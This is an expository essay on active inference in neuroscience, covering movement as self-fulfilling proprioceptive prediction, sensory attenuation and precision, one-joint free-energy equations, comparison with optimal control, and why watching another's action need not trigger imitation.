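# Action as self-fulfilling prediction: active inference, sensory attenuation and AI systems that act by predicting

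## What it means to say that a movement is a prediction

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience. It holds that the brain predicts the sensations a movement would cause, and that reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem then move the body until the sensations match the prediction. On this view, an intention to lift an arm is a kind of belief that the arm is rising. Karl Friston and his colleagues at University College London proposed the theory in 2009 and 2010. Researchers have since applied it to illusions, neurological and psychiatric symptoms, and robots. It is also relevant to AI systems whose outputs are both predictions and actions.

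### An arm at rest

A person sits with her forearm on a table and is about to lift it by bending her elbow. Her brain has only indirect access to the elbow's angle, through nerve signals from receptors in her muscles, tendons and joints. These signals supply proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement. The receptors that matter most here are the muscle spindles, which lie inside the muscle and fire faster when it lengthens. While the forearm lies on the table, the biceps is fairly long, and its spindles fire at a corresponding rate.

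To infer the elbow's angle from a firing rate, the brain needs a generative model, an internal model that predicts sensations from their supposed causes. For a given elbow angle, it predicts roughly how fast the spindles should fire and what image the eyes should receive. Perception uses the model in reverse to infer causes from sensations, which is hard because different causes can produce the same sensation. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, give the standard example from vision, where the size of an object's image on the retina depends on both the object's size and its distance. Touch is ambiguous in the same way, since pressure on the forearm may come from the arm pushing against something or from something pushing against the arm. Prior beliefs, meaning the model's expectations before it takes the current sensation into account, help determine which cause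 is more likely.

A prediction error is the difference between the predicted and the received sensation. It stays near zero as long as the woman correctly believes that her arm is on the table. If a friend lifts her wrist, the biceps shortens, the spindles fire more slowly, and an error appears. Adams and colleagues adopt a scheme called predictive coding. In this scheme, higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, lower levels send errors back, and each level revises its estimate until the errors are as small as possible.

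How far an error shifts the belief depends on precision, the inverse of variance. Precision weights an error or a prior belief by its assumed reliability, and it scales the error signal without changing its content. Suppose the prior belief puts the forearm 30 degrees above the table, the spindles signal 0 degrees, and both uncertainties are bell-shaped. If both have the same precision, the best estimate is 15 degrees. If the sensory evidence is nine times as precise, the best estimate is 3 degrees.

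### Two ways to remove an error

If nobody touches the arm but the brain starts to predict the sensations of a rising forearm, the spindles still fire at the resting rate, so there is an error. The brain can remove the error through perception, by changing its belief and concluding that the arm is still on the table. The body can also remove it through action, by changing the sensation. The biceps contracts, the forearm rises and the spindles slow down, which makes the prediction come true. Friston (2012), in *Embodied inference and spatial cognition*, calls predictions fulfilled through action "self-fulfilling prophecies".

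The machinery for action is the stretch reflex, which doctors test by tapping the tendon below the kneecap. The tap stretches the thigh muscle, its spindles fire, their nerve fibres excite motor neurons in the spinal cord, and the muscle contracts back towards its former length. The brain doesn't need to take part. Active inference adds a second input to this circuit, a prediction that descends from the motor cortex. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe the comparison between this prediction and the spindle signal as subtracting inhibitory from excitatory inputs, which leaves the motor neuron's voltage unchanged when the two match.

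Two different events can therefore set off the same contraction. A tap stretches the muscle beyond its predicted length, while a new prediction of a shorter muscle creates the same kind of mismatch without any stretching. In both cases, the motor neuron receives the mismatch, and the muscle shortens until the mismatch is gone.

A proprioceptive prediction error at the spinal cord drives the muscle and also travels up to the brain, and the theory needs a separate gain for each route. Reflex gain is how strongly the error drives the muscle. Ascending gain is how strongly it changes the brain's belief about what the body is doing. Papers in this literature often use only the term "sensory precision", and it can take some care to work out which gain it refers to.

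"Prediction" is also a slightly misleading word. Parr and colleagues point out that it means whatever the generative model implies about the sensations arriving now, and need not refer to the future. The person need not be aware of it either. Control engineers would call the same quantity a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat dial. Parr and colleagues treat the predicted state and the preferred state as the same.

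Adams and colleagues offer a way to distinguish predictions from motor commands, which a sceptic may suspect are the same thing under a new name. A command to one muscle should not depend on what the rest of the limb is doing, whereas a prediction specifies the consequences of a movement, and the muscle activity needed to produce them varies with the limb's position. They cite experiments by Michael Graziano, in which half a second of electrical stimulation at one point of a monkey's motor cortex brought the arm to a particular location wherever it had started, as if the stimulation had specified an outcome. The result is suggestive at best, because the stimulation is nothing like normal brain activity and critics have shown that it can override the cortex's own output.

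Adams and colleagues also compared the connections in the motor and visual systems. In the visual system, the connections that carry predictions down differ from those that carry errors up, both in the cortical layers they link and in how widely they spread. The descending motor connections resemble the downward visual ones in most respects, but within the cortex, more of them start in the upper layers, where upward visual connections mostly start.

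### Where the idea came from

The perceptual half of the theory goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist. He argued that seeing is unconscious inference, in which the brain works out which objects would have to be present to produce the image on the retina.

The motor half grew out of the physiology of reflexes. In the mid-twentieth century, Merton proposed the servo hypothesis, in which the brain sends the muscle spindles a desired muscle length through nerve cells called gamma motor neurons, and the stretch reflex then pulls the muscle to that length. The hypothesis failed because gamma motor neurons turned out to fire together with the alpha motor neurons that contract the muscle, not before them, and the stretch reflex turned out to be too weak to produce the movement alone. In its successor, the equilibrium-point hypothesis associated with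 Anatol Feldman, descending signals from the brain set only the threshold length at which the reflex begins to recruit the muscle, and the arm comes to rest where muscle force balances the load.

Researchers disagree about how close this is to active inference. Parr and colleagues present their own account as a version of it and regard the two as largely compatible. Thirteen years earlier, Adams and colleagues had insisted on two differences. The first is that Feldman's threshold is not a prediction, and a departure from it is not a prediction error. The second is that active inference specifies the whole course of a movement, including its velocity and acceleration, while the older theory specifies an end point. A third ancestor, ideomotor theory, holds that a strong enough expectation of a movement can produce it. People have long used this theory to explain Ouija boards.

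Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, treated perception and action as ways of reducing the same quantity, free energy. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising a sensation is under the generative model, and in the simple case it is a sum of squared prediction errors weighted by precision. They showed that a simulated agent could solve the mountain-car problem by reducing free energy, without any notion of reward. In this standard test, an underpowered car must first back away from a hill to gain the speed to climb it. Friston (2010), in *The free-energy principle*, proposed the same principle as an account of action, perception and learning.

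### The rival account

Experimenters most often compare active inference with a theory from engineering that does include motor commands. In this theory, an inverse model works out the command that will produce a desired result, and the command goes to the muscles. A copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts the sensory result. The brain then compares this prediction with the sensation that arrives. In the version proposed by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert, a small mismatch makes the sensation feel weaker, which would explain why one's own touch feels fainter than a stranger's. Both theories include a prediction and a comparison, so an experiment that finds only these does not favour either. The difference is that in active inference the prediction makes the arm rise, with no separate command for the brain to copy, whereas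 in the forward-model account the prediction is a by-product of the command and the arm would rise without it.

### Two problems

Just before the arm moves, the brain predicts a rising forearm while every receptor in the forearm signals that it is lying on the table. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) centres on this conflict. Ordinary inference would resolve it by dropping the belief that the forearm is rising, which would leave the brain unable to move the body. If the sensory evidence counts nine times as much as the belief, the predicted 30 degrees shrink to 3, the prediction that reaches the spinal cord shrinks with them, and the arm barely moves.

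*Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* describes the proposed solution, a temporary drop in the weight of sensory evidence relative to the prediction, which lets the prediction prevail and start the movement. The ascending gain has to fall while the reflex gain stays high enough to contract the muscle. If both fell, the belief would persist but the arm would not move. Reducing the weight of sensory evidence also makes the brain worse at noticing what the outside world does to the body. Brown and colleagues considered the alternative of holding the belief more firmly and leaving the weight of sensory evidence unchanged. Their simulated subject could then move, but it also inferred a nonexistent outside force pushing against it.

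The other difficulty arises when the woman keeps her arm on the table and watches her friend lift his. Active inference uses the same generative model for acting and for watching someone else act. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* describes a version of this idea by James Kilner and colleagues, in which the model has four levels: intentions, goals, the path of the limb, and muscles. Sharing only the upper levels would be harmless, since she can understand that her friend wants his cup without predicting anything about her own biceps. But according to *Active inference and speech motor control*, an observer generates all the predictions she would generate if she performed the action herself, including proprioceptive ones. At ordinary reflex gain, those predictions ought to lift her arm too.

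Some experimental evidence supports the premise that watching an action involves the observer's own proprioception. *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation* reports that vibrating participants' muscles to create an illusion of movement shifted their judgements about the timing of another person's action. Vibration at 40 hertz, which creates no such illusion, had no effect. The result shows that disturbing people's sense of their own body can affect how they perceive others. It does not establish whether the observer's brain sends the full set of predictions down towards the spinal cord.

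The speech paper's answer is again to turn down the precision of proprioceptive errors, so that they neither move the muscle nor revise the belief, while visual and auditory errors still inform the observer about the other person. Friston's 2012 paper illustrates the shared model with a simulated arm that produces handwriting. Some of the model's units respond both when the arm writes and when the model only watches the same writing. *The phantastic organ* presents this demonstration again. But the modellers removed the proprioceptive input for the watching condition. A real observer's muscle spindles keep firing, so her brain would need some mechanism to suppress the effect of that input.

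Lowering the precision is thus the proposed solution to both problems, but it has to mean different things in the two cases. The error at the spinal cord must still drive the muscle when the woman lifts her own arm, but not when she watches her friend's arm rise.

### A measured effect and its proposed cause

People feel a sensation as weaker when they produce it themselves than when it comes from outside. This measured effect, called sensory attenuation, is why people can hardly tickle themselves, and why they press too hard on their own skin when they try to reproduce a force that a machine has just applied to it. Active inference proposes that the cause is precision attenuation, a temporary fall in the precision given to sensory evidence during movement.

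The literature tends to use "sensory attenuation" both for a decrease in perceived intensity and for a decrease in the influence of ascending errors on belief. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* defines it as the first, then states that it is necessary for reflex arcs to operate. If the argument succeeds, reflex arcs need only the second, and the touch need not also feel faint. The distinction matters for the evidence because the forward-model account predicts the faintness too.

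Lower precision makes an estimate less certain but not necessarily smaller, so explaining why a self-made force feels weaker takes an extra assumption. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, a self-made force and an equal outside force produced similar estimates, but the estimate of the self-made force was less certain. They assumed that people report the lower edge of the 90 per cent confidence interval. A force of 2 newtons, give or take 0.2, would then feel like 1.8, and the same force give or take 0.8 would feel like 1.2. They acknowledged that few experiments had directly tested whether uncertainty makes a stimulus feel weaker, though background noise is known to make a tone sound quieter.

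A moving limb may also become less sensitive to all sensations, whether or not the brain predicted them. This is called sensory gating, and it complicates the comparison between the theories. During a movement, people feel even an experimenter's touch less well. Brown and colleagues count this against the forward model, because no copy of a motor command could predict that touch. Low precision across the whole sensory channel would easily explain the effect. A defender of the forward model can reply that gating is a separate process that occurs at the same time. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter has to keep the limb's movement the same and change only whether it produces the touch.

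## The mathematics of moving by predicting, and when sensation must be turned down

We can work out from a single joint when precise evidence of stillness prevents a movement and when it only slows the movement. Position 0 is the forearm on the table, and position 1 is the raised position the woman intends.

### Free energy for one joint

The sensed position, $s$, is the position that the muscle spindles signal. The belief, $\mu$, is the brain's current estimate of where the forearm is, and the prior expectation, $\eta$, is where the intention places it. Each comparison between them has a precision: $\pi_s$ for the sensory evidence and $\pi_p$ for the prior. (Here $\pi$ is only a label for precision, not the number 3.14.) Free energy, $F$, is then

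$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_s (s-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_p (\mu-\eta)^2$$

The first term grows as the belief moves away from the sensation, and the second grows as it moves away from the intention. The squares come from assuming that both uncertainties follow bell curves, because the negative logarithm of a bell curve is the squared distance multiplied by half the precision, plus a remainder that depends only on the precision. The remainder can be ignored while the precisions are fixed, but not if the brain can adjust them. Without it, the brain could bring $F$ to zero by treating all evidence as worthless.

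Perception moves the belief downhill on $F$. The rate of change of $\mu$ is the negative of the slope of $F$ with respect to $\mu$:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu} = \pi_s (s-\mu) + \pi_p (\eta-\mu)$$

The sensation pulls the belief one way and the intention pulls it the other. The belief settles where the pulls cancel, at an average weighted by precision:

$$\mu^{*} = \frac{\pi_s s + \pi_p \eta}{\pi_s + \pi_p}$$

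Action moves downhill on the same quantity, but it can do so only by changing the sensation. If $a$ is the activity of the muscle, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\,\pi_s (\mu-s)$$

where $\partial s/\partial a$ is how much the sensed position changes when the muscle activity changes. The intention $\eta$ does not appear in this equation. It can influence the muscle only by first shifting the belief, which is why evidence that holds the belief at 0 threatens the movement at all.

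Brown and colleagues use equations of the same form, but with more levels and beliefs about velocity, acceleration and higher rates of change as well as position. Their perception equation has an extra term that moves the estimated position at the estimated velocity. This term gives the equation the structure of a Kalman–Bucy filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

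### Twenty-two cycles or one

If the intention is 1, the sensed position is 0 and the prior precision is 1, the belief settles at 0.1 when the sensory precision is 9 and at 0.9 when it is 1/9.

Suppose the reflex now brings the arm all the way to the believed position, the spindles signal the new position, and the belief settles again. If this cycle repeats, the arm in the precise case goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. Each cycle removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after $n$ cycles the arm is at $1 - 0.9^n$, and first passes 0.9 on the 22nd cycle. In the imprecise case each cycle removes nine tenths of the remaining distance, so the arm reaches 0.9 on the first cycle.

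Precise sensation therefore slows the movement but does not prevent it. If the intention persists, each small movement provides evidence for a belief slightly closer to the intention. The conflict between intention and evidence appears to block movement only if the first cycle is considered alone.

### When slow becomes stuck

That result assumes that the intention lasts, nothing opposes the arm, and feedback arrives without delay. The table shows what happens in the same example when these assumptions fail.

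| Condition | Sensory precision 9 | Sensory precision 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting intention, no opposition | Reaches 0.9 after 22 cycles | Reaches 0.9 after 1 cycle |
| Intention lasts only 3 cycles | Gets to 0.27 | Gets to 0.999 |
| Lasting intention, but the arm loses a quarter of its height after each cycle | Levels off at 0.23 | Levels off at 0.73 |
| Intention lasts 3 cycles, with the same loss | Gets to 0.16 | Gets to 0.73 |
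| Constant load of 0.1, with a reflex force equal to the error | Never leaves the table | Settles at 0.89 |
| Feedback arrives one cycle late | Reaches 0.9 after 43 cycles | Reaches 0.9 after 1 cycle |

The model by Brown and colleagues has two of these conditions. The simulated subject's intention to move rose and fell like a bell curve in time, and the force the subject controlled decayed with a time constant of four time steps, each about a tenth of a second. If that force also builds up slowly, the subject will hardly move, because it loses part of the force at every step and soon stops intending to move.

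The effect of a load depends on how the reflex turns an error into force. In the action equation above, muscle activity keeps increasing as long as an error remains. Given time, it would overcome any constant load within the muscle's strength, so precise sensation would delay the lift but not prevent it. In threshold theories such as Feldman's, force is proportional to the distance from the threshold length, so a small error may never produce enough force to lift the load.

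Late feedback slows the change in belief because it carries evidence of where the arm used to be. It also makes a strong reflex overshoot, because the muscle keeps contracting after the arm has arrived. This limits how far a stronger reflex can make up for a belief that changes slowly.

In the 2025 review by Parr and colleagues, the brain compensates for the delay by using its beliefs about velocity and acceleration to project an old signal a short way forward. If the spindle signal is 50 milliseconds old and the forearm is rising at 2 units per second, the arm is now about 0.1 units higher than the signal indicates. The projection becomes less reliable as the delay grows or the movement becomes less smooth.

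### Is attenuation necessary?

Brown and colleagues conclude that sensory attenuation is necessary for behaviour under active inference. *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry* puts this especially strongly, suggesting that without attenuation an intention to move is "immediately subverted" by the evidence that one is not moving. The one-joint example does not support this as a general statement, because a lasting intention persists despite precise sensory evidence and the arm still reaches the intended position, though late.

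The belief's position depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. If the sensory precision stays at 9 and the prior precision rises from 1 to 81, the belief settles at 0.9, just as it did when sensation was imprecise. Brown and colleagues restored movement this way in their simulation, but doing so also produced the phantom outside force.

The phantom force arises because the model allows two causes of pressure on the skin, the subject's own push and a push from outside. During a movement, the sensed force always falls short of the predicted force, since otherwise there would be no error to drive the reflex. If the prediction and the sensation are both very precise, the model can account for the shortfall only by inferring an external force that pushes back. One can therefore defend a narrower claim, that a brief movement against decay or load needs a prior that outweighs the sensory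 evidence, and that lowering the sensory precision achieves this without producing a phantom force.

A later simulation gives further reason to doubt the broad version. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) state in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* that active inference requires sensory attenuation for movement. But later in the article they summarise a model of an arm reaching for targets, in which they raised sensory precision to mimic a failure of attenuation. The arm still moved fairly normally, though its tendon reflexes became greatly exaggerated.

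The model comes from *The computational neurology of movement under active inference* (Parr, Limanowski and colleagues, 2021). An imaginary target pulls the hand along, and higher levels of the model keep supplying the next target until the hand arrives. This intention lasts, so the one-joint example suggests that the hand should move. The exaggerated reflexes suggest a further reason, which involves what the precision multiplies.

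### One precision with two jobs

The count of 22 cycles relied on the assumption that the reflex always brings the arm to the believed position, however imprecise the sensation. But in the action equation of Brown and colleagues, sensory precision multiplies the error that drives the reflex, so lowering the precision also weakens the reflex.

The consequence is easy to calculate if the belief settles much faster than the arm moves. Substituting the settled belief into the weighted error gives

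$$\pi_s(\mu^{*}-s) = \frac{\pi_s\,\pi_p}{\pi_s+\pi_p}\,(\eta-s)$$

At the start of the movement, the drive to the muscle is 0.9 with a sensory precision of 9, and 0.1 with a sensory precision of 1/9. The higher precision makes the error one ninth as large but gives it 81 times the weight, so the arm moves faster. In this simplest case, where there is only one sensory precision, turning it down hinders the movement it was supposed to permit.

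This shows that the usual verbal explanation covers only half of what the precision does. It does not refute the simulations by Brown and colleagues, whose model has more levels and a precision that falls as the self-generated force rises. The equation applies a single weight to both the attenuated sensory errors and the errors that drive the reflex, but their anatomical diagram avoids the problem by putting the two in different places. The sensory errors are in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the errors that drive the reflex are in the motor neurons of the spinal cord.

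In *Reflections on agranular architecture*, Shipp, Adams and Friston (2013) argue that during action the spinal prediction error must have high precision, but the motor cortex must be shielded from it.

Both requirements can hold if the reflex gain, $g_r$, and the ascending gain, $g_a$, are separate. The drive to the muscle becomes

$$g_r(\mu^{*}-s) = \frac{g_r\,\pi_p}{\pi_p+g_a}\,(\eta-s)$$

With a reflex gain of 9 and an ascending gain of 1/9, the initial drive is 8.1. Swapping the two values reduces the drive to about 0.01.

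The theoretical drawback of separating the gains is that the strength of the reflex no longer follows from how reliable the sensation is. It becomes an extra setting that the brain has to choose on some other basis. Action still lowers free energy as long as the reflex gain is positive, so the basic principle survives.

Adams and colleagues accept the separation and propose a mechanism for it. They place the proprioceptive error in both the spinal cord, where it drives the muscle, and the thalamus, where it informs perception. Chemical modulators such as dopamine, along with synchronised firing, would set the gain in the brain. In the spinal cord, NMDA receptors would set it by amplifying a motor neuron's response to its inputs, and gamma motor neurons would set it by adjusting the sensitivity of the muscle spindles. The gamma route is imprecise, because a more sensitive spindle also sends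 a stronger signal to the brain.

They also suggest that many of the neurons running directly from the motor cortex to spinal motor neurons carry predictions of precision rather than of sensation. Most of these neurons are slow, which suits a gain signal, and their effects are largest in the small muscles of the hand, where the stretch reflex is weakest and most needs more gain. The conjecture is reasonable, but part of it depends on a connection to gamma motor neurons that nobody had demonstrated at the time.

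Shipp and colleagues also describe a structural form of shielding. In sensory areas of the cortex, ascending signals arrive mainly in the fourth of six layers. In the motor cortex, this layer is clearly visible in the human foetus at eight months but has largely receded by adulthood. They suggest that it recedes as the child acquires motor skills and spinal reflexes become able to correct errors locally. However, a permanently shielded motor cortex would have less need for a temporary drop in precision at each movement. The shielding is also incomplete, since neurons in the motor cortex respond when an experimenter moves the limb, and the somatosensory cortex receives the error and passes information on.

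In the 2025 review by Parr and colleagues, precision means reflex gain, and one function of the fibres descending from the cortex is to reduce it. Adams and Shipp describe similar fibres as increasing it during action. Both could be right at different moments, for instance if the cortex suppresses reflexes at rest and releases them for a movement. But the 2021 paper identifies the reduction in reflex gain with the sensory attenuation that accompanies self-generated movement, so the reflex would weaken just when it is needed to fulfil the prediction. Lowering the gain to damp the response to a tap on the tendon would also damp the response to the prediction, because the gain multiplies the difference between the predicted and sensed positions, whichever of the two has changed.

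Limanowski and colleagues say that precision means something slightly different at each level of a model, but the simulation they summarise has one sensory precision for the moving arm, which affects both the reflex and the belief. That may be why raising it left the reaching movements fairly normal. In the single-precision formula, a very high sensory precision raises the drive towards a ceiling set by the prior precision, rather than reducing it to zero, while the response to a tap keeps growing.

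### Where the inverse model goes

Optimal control, the main engineering theory of movement, has no comparable difficulty with gains. It looks for the commands that minimise a cost function, which measures things such as effort or inaccuracy. In its standard mathematical form, it uses two separate weights. Sensory noise determines how much new evidence changes the estimate of the arm's position, and the cost function determines how strongly the controller corrects the arm.

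The goal and the estimate are also separate quantities. A controller can store "goal 1, current position 0" without contradiction, and a reliable signal that the arm is at 0 helps it choose the right command. The arm can therefore start moving without the controller first suppressing that signal. Limanowski and colleagues accordingly say that only active inference requires attenuation for movement, although both theories allow for attenuated sensation.

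Optimal control instead has to explain the inverse model, which performs two conversions. To reach for a cup, the brain must turn a location in space into joint angles or muscle lengths, and then turn those into muscle forces. The first conversion has many solutions, because different postures can put the hand in the same place. The second depends on the arm's posture, any load, and the forces that the upper arm and forearm exert on each other as they swing.

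Adams and colleagues divide this work between the brain and the spinal cord. The generative model handles the first conversion by predicting the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the hand moved to the cup. The reflex arc handles the second, which they call almost trivial, because contracting the muscle that contains a particular stretch receptor changes that receptor's signal.

The 2021 model by Parr and colleagues carries out the first step as if a spring were pulling the hand towards the target. It multiplies the remaining distance by the rate at which the hand's position changes with each joint angle, which gives a turning force for each joint. Repeating this brings the hand to the target without solving for the final posture in advance. Parr and colleagues acknowledge that robot engineers use very similar methods. The model still converts positions in space into joint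 angles, but it does so a little at a time, as part of predicting how the arm will move.

The second step is harder to dismiss as trivial. A reflex can correct errors without information about the forces that caused them, but only after the errors appear. If the reflex were weak or late, the swinging segments of the arm would pull each other off course. Some neurons in the motor cortex combine information about turning forces at several joints, as an inverse model would need to. Adams and colleagues reply that a generative model in the motor cortex could need that information too.

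Adams and colleagues find support for their own view in an experiment by Raptis and colleagues, who applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of people holding the wrist either bent or straight. Identical pulses produced different patterns of muscle activity in the two postures, which suggests that the cortex does not send finished commands. Adams and colleagues concede that feedback from the wrist may already have altered the state of the motor cortex, so identical pulses need not have produced identical outputs.

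The other large change is that prior beliefs about the desired path replace cost functions. This assumes less than it appears to, because the complete class theorem implies that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. Parr and colleagues admit in the 2021 paper that this makes their scheme trivial in one sense, and say the task is to find which priors explain a given behaviour.

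Optimal control also explains why people making skilled movements tend to correct deviations that interfere with the task and leave the others alone. A reflex that pulled the arm back to a single predicted path would correct all of them. Active inference could reproduce the selective correction by assigning low precision to the deviations that don't matter, but then the precisions would determine which deviations get corrected, as the cost function does in optimal control.

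### Does movement require a false belief?

The philosopher Wanja Wiese argued in 2017 that, if active inference is correct, action depends on systematic misrepresentation. The one-joint example includes two possible misrepresentations. When the movement starts, the arm's believed position is 0.9, but its actual position is 0. The brain also treats the spindle signals as having a precision of 1/9, although their precision is 9 if they are as reliable as before. Limanowski and colleagues themselves call the descending predictions counterfactual, because they describe signals the person is not yet receiving.

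One reply is that the brain holds the belief only loosely when it attenuates sensation. The precision of a combined estimate is the sum of the prior and sensory precisions, so in the attenuated case it is about 1.1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.95. The estimate is 0.9, but with that much uncertainty the true position, 0, is still quite plausible. If the brain instead keeps the sensory precision at 9 and raises the prior precision to 81, the estimate is again 0.9, but its standard deviation is only about 0.1. The true position is then more than eight standard deviations away, so the brain is confident in a wrong estimate.

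The error may also be small at any given moment. Active inference predicts a whole path, which can start where the arm is and stay only slightly ahead of it as it moves. The error would then be the distance by which the arm lags behind the prediction. It can't be zero during the movement, because the reflex needs an error to correct, but it can be much smaller than the full distance from the table to the raised position.

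Under both replies, the brain still misjudges the precision of the spindle signals. Moving the arm makes the predicted position true, but it does not make those signals as unreliable as the brain assumes. Limanowski and colleagues insist that the brain must estimate precision correctly to avoid a range of disorders of perception and movement. That is hard to reconcile with a theory in which ordinary movement depends on underestimating the precision of sensory signals, unless the signals really do become less informative during movement.

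A different response is to deny that the predicted position is a claim about the present. Parr and colleagues stress in their 2021 paper that a "belief" here is only a probability distribution, possibly encoded by a group of neurons, and not something the person would agree with. In a later review, they equate it with a set point. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 15, the setting is not a false description of the room. But evidence that the room is at 15 is also no reason to change the setting. If the intention is a set point, evidence of stillness is likewise no reason to revise it, and the original argument for attenuation no longer applies.

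The brain could also represent both the intended position, in the motor cortex, and an accurate estimate of the actual position, in the somatosensory cortex. Shipp and colleagues come close to this by letting the same error update the body estimate while shielding the motor cortex from it. This would remove most of the misrepresentation and much of the conflict between the two gains. It would also give active inference a goal and a separate state estimate, which is how optimal control avoids both problems.

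## Why predicting another person's movement need not produce it

Separating the intended position of her arm from its actual position would help the woman lift it, but would not keep it still while she watches someone else move. When her friend reaches for his cup, her brain may predict the reach confidently and in detail, yet her own forearm has to stay on the table.

### From his hand to her muscles

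The shared model began as an explanation of mirror neurons. These cells, first found in the premotor cortex of monkeys, fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it. A 2017 review, *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, describes the steps that Kilner and colleagues proposed. The observer sees the arm moving and guesses its goal, the cup. She predicts the motor command behind the movement from that goal, then uses her own motor system to predict the arm's path from that command. She compares the predicted path with the one she sees. She uses any mismatch to correct the inferred command, and then uses the corrected command to correct the inferred goal.

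Predicting the movement from a guessed goal helps because the same movement can serve different purposes. The friend may want to drink from the cup or clear it away, and his arm may take the same path either way. An observer who knows that the cup is empty can infer that he means to clear it away.

In this version, there was no risk that watching a movement would make the observer imitate it. Commands were among the things she inferred, so she could infer that her friend's brain had sent a command to his biceps without her own brain sending one to hers. The risk arose when Friston and his colleagues replaced commands with proprioceptive predictions that reflexes carry out.

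Shipp and colleagues hold that a mirror neuron's activity predicts both how an action looks and how it feels. They ask why, then, people do not automatically mimic what they see. They allow one exception, young infants, who copy movements involuntarily (echopraxia).

### Settings for acting, watching and resting

The proposed explanation is that the brain holds separate expectations about the precision of motor and sensory signals. Under this proposal, it gives proprioceptive errors more weight when acting and less weight when watching someone else act. *Active inference and speech motor control* also proposes this reduction during watching.

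| Situation | Reflex gain | Ascending gain | Weight on vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting her own arm | High | Low | Enough to guide the hand, but low for other people's movements |
| Watching her friend reach | Almost zero | Low | High for his movement |
| Resting attentively | Ordinary, to hold her posture | High | Ordinary |

Neither paper gives numbers for these settings, and neither gives a setting for rest. The last row follows from Brown and colleagues' argument that a person must weight her sensations heavily to notice what the outside world does to her.

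Shipp and colleagues also suggest how the brain could apply these precision settings. Some premotor neurons would send precision signals towards the motor cortex and spinal cord, and others would send them to the parietal areas that process the sight of other people's actions. These have to be different neurons, because watching requires low precision on the motor route and high precision on the visual one. In monkeys, some mirror neurons fire during action and fall quiet during watching, so they could be the ones that serve the motor route.

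Low reflex gain, the setting for watching, would cause a problem if the woman stood up and watched her friend walk. Under active inference, she stays upright because her brain predicts the sensations of an upright body and her reflexes correct any departure from them. If her brain turned the reflex gain in her legs almost to zero to avoid walking, she would lose the corrections that keep her standing. Setting the gain separately for each muscle doesn't help, because walking and standing use the same muscles. The gain multiplies the whole error, so it can't preserve the part that concerns her posture while blocking the part that concerns his steps.

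The low ascending gain is also hard to reconcile with the vibration experiment in *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation*. If the observer's brain gave almost no weight to signals from her own muscles, false signals from those muscles should not have altered her judgement of when another person moved. Perhaps the gain is only partly reduced, or the vibration affected her judgement by a route that the theory does not describe. According to the paper, an observer keeps testing her predictions against what she sees, whereas an imagined movement runs without any check.

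### How much leakage is too much

The reflex gain during watching can't be merely low, because small errors accumulate. Suppose the friend has raised his arm to position 1 and holds it there, while the woman's arm is at position 0. Let $\ell$ be the leak, the fraction of the remaining distance that her reflex covers in each cycle. If nothing pulls the arm back, its position after $n$ cycles is

$$x_n = 1 - (1-\ell)^n$$

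With a leak of 2 per cent, her arm is halfway up after 35 cycles and has covered about 64 per cent of the distance after 50, which is two and a half seconds of watching if a cycle takes 50 milliseconds. Her arm will rise no more than 1 per cent of the distance in that time only if the leak is about 0.02 per cent or less. Even then, if he holds his arm up for a minute, hers will have covered about a fifth of the distance.

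The weight of a real forearm helps keep an observer's arm still. In the example of the constant load, the arm stays on the table until the reflex force exceeds 0.1. If the force is proportional to the error, a leak of 2 per cent produces a force of 0.02 and never lifts the arm. But in the action equation, muscle activity accumulates, so the weight would only delay the movement. The activity would grow by 0.02 in each cycle and match the load after five cycles, unless it also faded between cycles. Under either version, weight does not prevent movements that meet little resistance, such as turning the hand over.

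There is a more robust way to keep the arm still, which is to predict that it is still. Suppose this second prediction makes the reflex remove half of any displacement in each cycle, while the 2 per cent leak continues. The arm settles where the two pulls cancel:

$$0.02\,(1-x) = 0.5\,x, \qquad x \approx 0.04$$

Her arm stays within 4 per cent of the table however long she watches. The prediction that holds her arm down would also hold her upright, so the difficulty about posture disappears. The drawback is that her brain now needs separate predictions for his elbow and hers, and has to keep track of which is which.

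### Who is about to move?

The gain account may need the same information. Limanowski and colleagues stress that sensory signals alone do not reveal how reliable they are, so the brain has to infer their precision as well as their causes. In the circuit that Shipp and colleagues propose, precision depends on what the brain takes to be happening. They leave open whether it arises within the sensory cortex, in an outside system that controls attention, or through chemical modulators. In each case, the reflex gain depends on who is moving.

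This need not be circular, because vision usually shows who is moving without help from proprioception. The moving arm is across the table and attached to the friend's shoulder. But identifying the mover takes time, and if the reflex gain stayed high until then, the reflex would already have moved the woman's own arm most of the way, which it can do in one cycle. The gain therefore has to be low by default and rise only when she is about to act herself.

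At that moment, though, nobody has moved. She may expect her friend to reach for the pot because his cup is empty, or she may be about to reach for it herself. She sees the same scene in both cases and, if the model really is shared, predicts the same reach. But her reflex gain should be high only if she is about to reach for the pot herself. Something in her brain other than the predicted reach must therefore distinguish the two cases before the gain changes.

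Friston (2012), in *Prediction, perception and agency*, asks whether a person who expects her fingers to move, and whose reflexes then move them, needs to know that she initiated the movement, and whether she can tell herself from another agent. He calls these deep questions and does not answer them directly. But he says elsewhere in the article that people's behaviour depends heavily on their beliefs about the intentions of others, and that this requires an internal model of oneself in relation to others. That comes close to conceding that the model must represent who is acting.

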